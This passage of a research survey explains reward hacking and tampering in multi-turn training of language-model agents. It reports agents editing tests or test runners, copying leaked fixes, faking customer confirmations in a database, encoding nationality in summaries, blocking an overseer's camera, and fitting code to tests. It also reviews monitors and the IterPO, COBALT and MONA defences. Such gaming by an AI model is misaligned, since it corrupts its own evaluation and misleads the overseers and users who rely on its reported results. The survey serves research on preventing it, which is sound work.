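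The researchers fixed the problem by mostly restricting the agent to clicks. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. This changed the policies available to the agent instead of correcting the reward. The restriction is practical when the environment can detect success by itself, but a customer-support agent needs some way to close a case.

The agent had no access to the scoring process, so the likely causes are a flawed reward and a longer horizon. The experiment can't separate their effects because the single-turn and multi-turn versions differed in both. The two may also have interacted. Declaring the task complete halfway through a recorded sequence would lose the point for the right type of action, but in multi-turn training the agent could make any turn the last one. Marklund and colleagues' sales agent instead had an incentive never to finish.

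### When an agent can change its own score

A single reply usually misleads a grader through its content. For example, in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages and scored the pages with judges that looked only at fixed evidence, such as source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that operated the finished pages in a browser avoided this problem.

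An agent with tools may also be able to change the evidence used to score it. Suppose a support agent's score depends on a database field that records whether the customer has confirmed the solution. If the agent can edit that field, it could record a confirmation the customer never gave. A model without tools could falsely write that the customer confirmed the solution, but a careful grader might notice.

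Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced a model for such cases, the *corrupt-reward MDP*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function $C_s$ for each state, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that corrupted state, the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward is. The support agent's corrupted states are those in which it has set the field falsely.

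Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the observed reward is a second reward function on the same states. The earlier theorems about proxies therefore still apply, but the state now includes part of the scoring process. A sequence of actions that would otherwise earn nothing can lead to a state where the score is wrong.

Their "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that an agent can't solve this problem from observed rewards alone. It measures *regret*, which here means how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its environment. The proof compares two environments:

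1. Take any environment with rewards between 0 and 1. In its mirror image, the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards are the same as before.
2. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically. If it earns a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first, it earns $t-G$ in the second.
3. Let $M$ and $m$ be the best and worst possible totals in the first environment. The agent's regret is $M-G$ there and $G-m$ in the mirror image. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

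If the best total is 9 and the worst is 1, every agent loses at least 4 in one of the two environments. The proof doesn't depend on the transition function, so it also holds in a bandit.

Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out some kinds of corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider environments in which certain states are known to be safe and only a limited number of others are corrupt. They also consider agents that learn about a state's reward from sources outside that state. A protected copy of the database would be such a source for the support agent.

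In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term *reward tampering* only for inappropriate influence on the scoring process itself. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by editing the program that calculates its score, or with the function's inputs, as when the support agent sets the field. Exploiting a mistake in an unaltered reward function is gaming. Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction and call their results "feedback gaming", because the chatbot exploited how users gave ratings more than it changed the users' preferences.

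Tampering can happen in a single turn. If a model's reply is a program and the grader runs it, the program may be able to interfere with the grader. The problem is still a bandit if the developers restore the grader after every episode, because the same program then always gets the same mistaken score. If the interference lasted, one reply would affect the scores of later ones, and the problem would become sequential. Access to the scoring process and a long horizon are therefore separate conditions, although giving a model tools often creates both.

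### Coding agents and their tests

Training for coding agents often provides both. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers usually take a real bug from a public software project, return the code to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair it. They then run hidden tests on the result to determine the reward.

The Qwen Team reviewed attempts at such tasks by its Qwen-Turbo model. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

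| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving files that contain the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the first two behaviours are tampering as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define it, and attempts that included them passed less often than average. That doesn't prove tampering was useless, since agents may have turned to it on tasks they couldn't solve. The most successful shortcut was finding the answer. An agent that copies the official fix may submit good code, in which case it should pass the tests. The reward is still flawed, because the developers wanted the agent to learn to repair software and the tests check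 only the result.

The team then trained a version with a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and penalised suspicious ones. They regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the two below it.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
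| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Someone who looked only at the test results would choose the model trained without the monitor, even though it passed far fewer tasks legitimately. That model's legitimate pass rate dropped sharply late in training, while its overall pass rate could stay high.

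The monitor both shaped the training and measured the outcome, so any shortcut it missed counts as a legitimate pass. Such misses may be common. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models on 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, averaging about 26 messages each. The best model scored 63% at detecting hacks when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. The Qwen Team's monitor looked for specific patterns in detailed logs, which may be an easier task, and newer models may do better.

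Other developers describe leaked solutions as a recurring problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate agent to search the training environments for weaknesses, and the agent found many that had not appeared during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered fixes from project histories and leftover copies of the code. The developers removed these sources. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them so that an agent's edits could not affect its score. Isolating and restoring the files removes one form of access to the scoring process but leaves the task the same length, so training with and without this step would show how much that access matters.

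*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems. An exploitable evaluator provided the reward, while a stricter one checked the same submissions without influencing training. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much of the score came from the first evaluator's weaknesses, without requiring a monitor to recognise each hack. This design isolates the effect of the flawed evaluator, but not that of a longer horizon.

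*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) covers models trained over many turns on coding tasks that they could hack. The researchers tested these models on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by hacking or by writing special cases for the tests. They ran one set of these tasks with and without tools, which can show whether a habit learned with tools persists without them, but not whether single-turn training would have produced the same habit. To find that out, researchers would need to train the same model on the same tasks with one submission or many, and with the tests protected or editable.

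## Breaking multi-turn training into single-turn problems

Developers can keep a multi-turn environment and still make each training update resemble a bandit problem, with one history, one reply and one score. Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), COBALT and MONA all do this. They differ in where the histories and scores come from, which affects the kinds of reward hacking they can prevent.

### A set-up move in two turns

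Suppose a support agent has two turns. On the first, it can ask for the order number or relabel the case as one that needs no reply from the customer. On the second, it can try to solve the problem or just close the case. For the first turn, a rater gives a reward of 0.1 for asking and 0 for relabelling. The second turn's reward is 1 if the system records a solution and 0 otherwise. Because of a loophole, the system records a solution whenever the agent closes a relabelled case. The table shows average rewards.

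| First action | Reward for first action | Reward for then trying to solve | Reward for then closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the order number | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Relabel the case | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Without discounting, relabelling and then closing earns 1, while asking and then trying to solve the problem earns 0.7. At any discount factor above 0.25, ordinary multi-turn training teaches the agent to relabel, because it gives the first action credit for the second reward.

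*Myopic training* scores each action only by its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, although the episode still has two turns. On the first turn, the agent compares a reward of 0.1 with 0 and asks for the order number. On the second, it compares 0.6 with 0 and tries to solve the problem. Its measured total is 0.7 instead of 1, but it solves 60% of cases instead of none.

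The rater doesn't need to know about the loophole. But if the rater gave both first actions 0, the myopic agent would have no reason to prefer asking.

### IterPO: an estimated value as the reward

Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO for developers who can log conversations with real users but can't put those users inside a training loop. Each round has four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
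2. For each reply, add up the discounted rewards that followed it.
3. Train a model to predict this sum from the history and the reply. Its prediction is an estimate of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from giving reply $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.
4. Run single-turn GRPO with this estimate as the reward model, then deploy the new policy.

The replies written in step 4 don't need a response, so the update is a bandit problem. GRPO maximises the estimate for each reply separately instead of summing it over turns, which avoids the double counting that occurs when trainers add up value-like ratings. Each score still includes the reply's later consequences, unlike in myopic training.

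The method's guarantee is a standard policy improvement theorem. Suppose that in every state, the new policy $\pi'$ has an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's. Then its return is at least as high from every starting state. The proof writes the gain in return from any starting state as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\big[\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of the new policy's visits that go to state $s$. The inner sum is never negative, so the return can't fall. The theorem assumes exact values of $Q^\pi$ and an improvement in every state, not just an average improvement over the logged ones.

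The guarantee applies to the measured reward, so it does not prevent reward hacking. In the support example, suppose the starting policy closes 10% of relabelled cases and tries to solve all the others. With $\gamma = 0.9$, asking has a value of 0.64 and relabelling 0.41, so the first update favours asking. But that update also teaches the agent to close any relabelled case, because closing earns 1 and trying to solve it earns only 0.4. If the next log includes a few relabelled cases, the estimated value of relabelling rises to 0.90, and the second update teaches the agent to relabel. IterPO therefore learns the same hack as ordinary multi-turn training, but takes two rounds.

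Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games over four rounds of 400 conversations each. A 7-billion-parameter model played both the agent and its partner, but only the agent learned. The table compares IterPO with GRPO at a discount factor of zero. It shows the average discounted return on new scenarios, where higher is better.

| Game | Starting model | Myopic GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
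| Selling a second-hand item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Forming a project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Accounting for later consequences made little difference in the games about selling an item and dividing camping supplies, but it raised the return by 0.07 to 0.12 in the games about job offers, about alliances, and about books, hats and balls. IterPO had the highest return of the methods tested in every game except the one about camping supplies, where a method that learned from whole conversations marked as successes or failures reached 0.54.

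Discounting let agents raise their return by closing deals sooner, but the deals themselves also improved. The reward was the value of the deal, which was also the real goal, so these experiments don't show how IterPO behaves with a faulty reward.

### COBALT: one step from a stored attempt

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, use a simpler method for programming problems. The model writes a program, sees the result of one failing public test, and tries again. The reward for each program is the share of hidden tests it passes. Training works as follows:

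1. A reference model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three programs per attempt.
2. The researchers keep attempts that include at least one correct program and remove problems that are too easy.
3. They cut these attempts into partial histories.
4. The model in training writes the next program for each partial history, and GRPO reinforces programs according to their immediate reward.

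When training is split into single turns, the histories are fixed and each score is independent of later turns, as in a contextual bandit. The model sees the results of earlier mistakes in the stored histories, but training doesn't reward or penalize a program for its effect on later turns.

Chen and colleagues justify this with *one-step recoverability*, meaning that no single action can lower the best achievable return by more than 1, the maximum reward for one turn. A bad program wastes a turn, but the model can still write a correct one on the next. Deleting a customer's database could violate the condition by making success impossible on every remaining turn.

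The condition doesn't guarantee that myopic training is optimal. An agent might lose little by asking for the order number a turn later, but if asking earns no immediate reward, the agent never learns to ask under myopic training. Chen and colleagues' argument for programming relies on a stronger property, that the best achievable future reward is the same whatever program the model writes now.

COBALT clearly improved performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the last of up to eight turns.

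| Model | Before training | After single-turn training | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 22.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 |

The gains over the original models were 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. Qwen3 trained with COBALT also scored 34.9%, compared with published results of 30.5% and 33.1% for two online multi-turn methods at the same turn, but those methods used different training data.

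The models still followed incorrect feedback. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising their programs. The success rate of Qwen3 trained with single-turn reinforcement learning and then COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. GPT-5, used as a judge, found 855 turns in which this model had changed its program to fit the wrong tests, compared with 229 for the original Qwen3.

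Chen and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking*, but the training reward came from the hidden tests, so fitting a wrong public test would not have raised it. More likely, the model learned to trust the feedback because it was usually correct in the stored histories.

This problem is easy to address with stored histories. Chen and colleagues added about 6,900 examples with incorrect feedback to Qwen3's training data, without generating new attempts. The number of turns in which the model followed wrong tests fell from 855 to 85, and the success rate now rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight turns. Performance on LiveCodeBench fell slightly, perhaps because the model had become too reluctant to act on correct feedback.

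### MONA: a forecast from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent what they call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two actions are needed and neither is enough alone, as with relabelling and closing. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores each action by

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule, but must not base the judgement on what actually happens next. The trainer collects complete episodes, cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each reward and updates the model on each step separately.

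As in a bandit, no later reward affects an action's score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training therefore gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it does give the agent an incentive to impress the overseer. The histories come from the agent's own episodes, so they change as it learns.

The paper tests MONA in three environments designed to make multi-step hacking possible:

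| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | To repeat one trivial test ten times and return a constant | To write varied tests and working programs |
| Summarise a loan application without revealing nationality, then decide from the summary | To convey nationality through the summary's tone | To write neutral summaries and decide without using nationality |
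| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards, so the difference between them came from whether the first action got credit for the second reward.

MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced decisions that were nearly always correct, and MONA's were correct about 70% of the time, roughly the best possible without using nationality. In the programming task, MONA's programs scored lower on the tests the model had written but higher on separate, reliable tests.

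In these tasks, MONA gave up performance that the designers did not want, but it can also give up useful strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that experts at first took for a mistake and that an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. The paper does not recommend MONA for systems of its time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

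*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the camera task further and confirmed the original team's results from their released data, but did not repeat the full training runs. The ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

The original agent received perfect forecasts, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced these forecasts with predictions from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to hack. The results therefore don't show whether MONA is safe with a learned overseer.

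One reader of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, asked whether agents would learn to choose actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish little. A reply argued that fairly weak agents would probably just be somewhat inefficient, because the overseer sees the history and can approve a correction on the next step. Another reader wanted tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being easy to hack. The team had tried more realistic tasks, but found multi-step reinforcement learning on language models too difficult to get working at the time.

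### Where later consequences enter

| Method | Source of histories | Score for a reply | How later consequences enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterPO | Conversations from the latest deployment | Estimated return | Through outcomes in the logs |
| COBALT | Attempts by a reference model | Immediate test results | Only through the stored histories |
| MONA | The agent's current episodes | Immediate reward plus approval | Through the overseer's forecast |

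IterPO and MONA are closely related. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces a policy at least as good as an expert's if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the expert's policy. Jiang and colleagues use the same policy improvement theorem. The important difference is whose future behaviour the values describe. MONA can use the values of a trusted policy that would never exploit a loophole, whereas IterPO uses those of the agent's own latest policy. Under IterPO, once the agent learns to exploit a loophole, the actions that set it up become more valuable.

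Outcome-based values can cause this problem even if they come from a different model. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the resulting reward served as the approval. The trained agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. The support example shows why this can happen without coordination between the two steps. If the starting policy closes more than about 52% of relabelled cases, relabelling has the higher value from the beginning, so IterPO learns it in the first round.

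A trainer can also choose a horizon between one step and the full episode. In the camera task, longer horizons made hacking more common, but agents with inaccurate forecasts needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could use longer horizons without learning to hack. A trainer who doesn't know how many steps a hack requires can't tell in advance which horizons are safe.

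### Single-step hacks, value errors and new states

All three methods can still teach a hack that fits into one reply. If another system had already relabelled a support case, all three would teach the agent to close it. In MONA's programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long programs removed the benefit of doing this, but a general-purpose agent may have many other single-step hacks. Developers can make each step smaller and easier to judge, but the overseer then has to forecast further ahead.

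Errors in the estimated value are a particular problem for IterPO. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimate over all states and replies, and let $\delta_s$ be how far the optimiser falls short of the best possible result in state $s$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards the previous policy, Jiang and colleagues prove that the improvement in return is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi'}\Big[\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\delta_s-2\varepsilon\Big].$$

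Their experiments used no KL penalty. Without one, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ and perfect optimisation, an error of 0.01 could in the worst case lower the return by 0.2, which is more than IterPO gained in any of the six games. The returns rose in the experiments, but the estimate, like other learned rewards, is least reliable for replies that the deployed policy rarely gives, and GRPO tends to find the overestimated ones. Each new deployment helps correct these errors by providing data on how those replies turn out.

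Each update also changes which states the agent visits. Suppose a new policy gains 0.05 in value in states that make up 99% of the log and loses 0.5 in the other 1%. Averaged over the log, it appears to improve by about 0.04. If it then visits the states where it does worse 20% of the time, the average becomes a loss of 0.06, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return falls by 0.6. A penalty on shifts in visited states could limit this. IterPO collects a new log after each update, but by then users have already dealt with the worse policy.

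COBALT uses the same stored histories throughout training, even as the policy shifts away from the one that produced them. Chen and colleagues prove that if the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\eta$ in every state, ignoring this shift lowers average reward over $T$ turns by at most a constant times $T\sqrt{\eta}$. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of $(T-1)\sqrt{\eta/2}$. For three turns, this reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when $\eta$ is only 0.5 nats for an entire program, so the guarantee is weak for substantial updates. In practice, the shift seems to have done little harm. Models trained on histories of up to three turns kept improving their programs over eight turns, and models could learn from a different model's histories.

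With MONA, the histories stay current, but the overseer's forecasts may become less accurate as the agent reaches unfamiliar states. Even accurate forecasts don't rule out every multi-step hack, because each step towards one might look like the best action at the time. Farquhar and colleagues think the agent is much less likely to find a hack this way than through training that rewards the whole sequence.
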